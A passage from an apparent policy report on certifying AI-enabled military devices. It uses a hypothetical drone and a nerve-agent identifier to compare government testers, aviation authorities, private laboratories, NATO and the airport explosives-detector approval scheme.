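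| 2027, House subcommittee draft | $127.4 million |

Congress resisted the cuts for 2026. ArcaMax reported that lawmakers provided about $18 million more than the White House had requested and added a non-binding statement of concern about the loss of staff. The defence law for 2026 also requires the department to request enough money for the office to do its job. But the 2027 request is two-thirds below the 2026 figure, and the House subcommittee would restore only $15 million, leaving the office with 62% less than in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft in mid-November, six weeks into the financial year, so the outcome was undecided.

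DOT&E has also withdrawn its annual reports from public view, including those that had been public for years. Readers now need a departmental identity card to open them. An official said that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News. That risk is real for new reports, but hiding old ones achieves less because adversaries have had years to copy them. Without public reports, a fire department or a foreign buyer gains little from the office's work.

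PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, reports that a Senate proposal would make the commander of a new robotics command the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. The commander could also buy limited test or prototype equipment. The command would understand drones well, but it might have to judge systems it had chosen. If Congress creates the command, an outside tester should hold the independent test data and report separately.

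### Military aviation authorities

An aviation authority can stop an aircraft from flying, which DOT&E cannot do. Britain set up its Military Aviation Authority in 2010 after Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod crash. It belongs to the defence ministry but is separate from the units that buy and fly aircraft. In the United States, each military service has its own airworthiness officials. The authorities in both countries can examine classified designs and have experience deciding how much risk an aircraft may pose to people on the ground.

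An aviation authority could check that the invented drone stays in its area, lands when its battery runs low and does not fall on a crowd. It might also catch an autopilot fault like the one that crashed the YFQ-42A. But mislabelling a lorry does not affect how the drone flies, so the authority would normally leave the testing of vehicle recognition to others.

Giving it that task would also require new standards. Aviation engineers normally trace each part of a program to a written requirement and then test it. They cannot do this for a neural network, because no written requirement corresponds to any one of its millions of parameters.

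Two aviation standards bodies, SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, have been working on this problem since 2019. Their joint standard (SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324) focuses on the data and the development process. Developers would define the operating conditions, show that their data covers them, and check that the model still behaves properly on the aircraft's computer. The first edition deals with models that finish learning before they enter service, such as the drone's.

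The standard was still a draft at the end of 2025, so a programme office should check for a final version before putting it in a contract. In November 2025 EASA, Europe's civil aviation regulator, proposed its own guidance on trustworthy AI. Military authorities could borrow from both documents, but they would still have to set the acceptable miss rate for tasks such as detecting tanks.

### Private laboratories and assessors

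Private assessors could provide staff that governments lack. A national accreditation body can check that a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests, usually against the standard ISO/IEC 17025. The laboratory's results are then more credible than the supplier's own, but the accreditation covers only those tests. For example, accreditation for measuring battery life does not show that a laboratory can test a neural network.

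Kim and colleagues argue for outside assessors because they have fewer conflicts of interest. They distinguish an audit, which usually checks results after a system is in use, from assurance, which also examines how people build the system and recommends improvements along the way. Their method has four parts:

- a chart of who is responsible for what;
- interview questions for everyone from managers to the people a system affects;
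- a scale for grading each stage of the work;
- a template for the final report.

The team tried the method on a tool that tags documents for a large company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing, and interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the method is usable and finds problems specific to each system. But the team was testing its own method, and neither trial shows how it would work on a classified system or a device in the field. The team defines a third party as anyone outside the group that designs, builds and deploys the system. That definition could include a colleague from another department of the same company, so a defence buyer should set a stricter rule.

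Few firms are likely to volunteer for such scrutiny. A company with a good product might welcome the publicity, but one with a weak product has good reason to refuse. Firms are much more likely to accept scrutiny when a sale depends on it. In November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing in cybersecurity certification for its contractors, many of which will need a private assessor's approval to win certain contracts. A buyer could require an assessment of the model in the same way.

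The Pentagon also uses outside assessors for its Blue UAS list of approved drones. They check for banned components, particularly Chinese ones, and for security weaknesses. This lets the Pentagon examine more drones than its own staff could. One assessor, AUVSI, is a trade association that represents drone makers, so the Pentagon needs to watch for conflicts of interest even when it uses outsiders. The assessors do not test whether a drone can tell a tank from a lorry, so a place on the list does not show that it can.

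The supplier usually pays the private assessor, so it can try several and publish only the best result. As with frequent updates, repeated attempts make a model that falls short more likely to pass. If a drone has a 10% chance of passing one laboratory's test, and its maker tries five laboratories with separate test data, the chance of at least one pass is about 41%.

The accreditation body can prevent this by requiring laboratories to register each test before it starts and to report failures as well as passes.

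Secrecy need not rule out testing by private laboratories. Private laboratories already test commercial security products that protect American national security systems, under a scheme run by the National Security Agency, which reviews their work and issues the certificate. Under a similar scheme, a private laboratory with security clearance could test the drone's model while the government controls the secret pictures and decides whether the model has passed.

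Nerve agent is harder to share than secret pictures. International law tightly restricts who may make or hold it, and only a few private laboratories have permission. Most tests of the chemical identifier on real nerve agent would therefore have to take place in a government laboratory, such as Porton Down in Britain or the US Army's chemical centre at Edgewood, Maryland.

### NATO

A NATO certificate could save a supplier from repeating the same tests for up to 32 member countries. NATO already publishes common military standards, including some for drone airworthiness, but each country decides whether to adopt them and has its own officials approve the aircraft.

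In February 2023 NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which it aimed to finish by the end of that year. The standard was meant to help companies and institutions check that AI projects follow international law and NATO's principles, such as reliability and traceability. NATO does not appear to have published a version that a laboratory could use to pass or fail a product. In 2024 NATO also announced plans for a shared AI testing network that would use test centres in member countries.

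Members may be reluctant to reveal their drones' weaknesses to 31 other governments. But they could agree on how to run a test and accept each other's results for less sensitive claims, such as battery life. Vehicle recognition would still need some testing in each country's conditions.

### How airport explosives detectors get approved

American airports provide a working example of certification for detection instruments. US law requires the government to certify machines that automatically screen checked bags for explosives before airports can use them. The Transportation Security Laboratory in New Jersey tests each type of machine with real explosives, measuring how often it detects them and how often it raises a false alarm. The required rates are secret. The laboratory belongs to the research branch of the Department of Homeland Security, so it is separate from the Transportation Security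 Administration (TSA), which buys and runs the machines. The TSA also tries new equipment in realistic conditions before buying it in large numbers.

This arrangement would suit the chemical identifier. A government laboratory has the dangerous samples, an outsider cannot look up the pass mark, and a supplier cannot choose which results to count. The certificate applies to one combination of hardware and detection software, so a supplier cannot simply transfer it to a new model.

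The airport scheme also had problems after certification. GAO found in 2011 that airports were still using machines set to detection standards from 1998 and 2005, although the TSA had issued stricter ones in 2010. In 2019 it reported that the laboratory had retested samples of two other kinds of detector used in airports and found that some no longer met the requirements. The TSA had no routine process for checking detection performance after installation. The identifier's certificate should therefore have an expiry date, and the laboratory should recall a few devices each year for testing.

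Frequent updates would strain the scheme further. If a laboratory can test ten samples of nerve agent a day, repeating the identifier's 388-sample detection trial would take about eight working weeks. A supplier that retrains the model every two months would have a new version ready about when the laboratory certified the old one.

American regulators of medical devices have a partial answer. Since 2022, the law has let the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan for future changes along with the device. In the plan, the maker describes what it may change and how it will test each change. Changes that stay within the plan do not need a new approval.

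For the identifier, the laboratory could save the spectra from its 388 samples and run each new model on them. This would take minutes and use no additional nerve agent. A change to the laser or lens would still require new samples, because the old spectra would not show the effect of the change. As with any secret test set, the laboratory should also replace some of the spectra regularly. With these precautions, the airport scheme could work for a model that changes a few times a year, but probably not for one that changes every week.

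### Who could certify the two invented devices

A certifier needs a pass mark as well as the skill and independence to run a test. None of the standards described here sets a limit on how many armoured vehicles a drone may miss or how often an identifier may fail to detect nerve agent. The testing methods that Memorandum 11 ordered could help certifiers measure these errors in the same way, but only if officials release the methods.

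No single certifier is suited to assessing a whole deployment. Dividing the work makes more sense, with government testers judging the claims that could get people killed if they were wrong, and private assessors judging those that can be tested without nerve agent or secret data. The official who authorises the device should receive all the certificates together, with a list of what none of them covers.

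| Claim | Who could certify it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier of either device manages its AI work properly | An accredited private body, using ISO/IEC 42001 | It does not test the device |
| The identifier will not ignite flammable gas | An accredited private laboratory | It does not test the model |
| The identifier detects listed nerve agents | A government chemical laboratory | Each new model or laser needs another check |
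| The identifier rarely raises false alarms on household powders | An accredited private laboratory, with samples chosen by the buyer | Local powders may differ |
| A firefighter can use the identifier correctly | A training body independent of the supplier | Skills fade without practice |
| The drone flies safely | A military aviation authority | It does not test vehicle recognition |
| The drone has no banned parts or known security holes | An outside assessor, under government supervision | New security holes may appear |
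| The drone's model recognises vehicles within its operating limits | Independent government testers, with help from private laboratories that have security clearance | No common pass mark, and too few government staff |
| An operator can catch enough of the drone's mistakes | Independent government testers | The result depends on the number of drones per operator |
| Either device is worth using on a particular mission | Nobody; the authorising official has to decide | The decision depends on the mission as well as the device |
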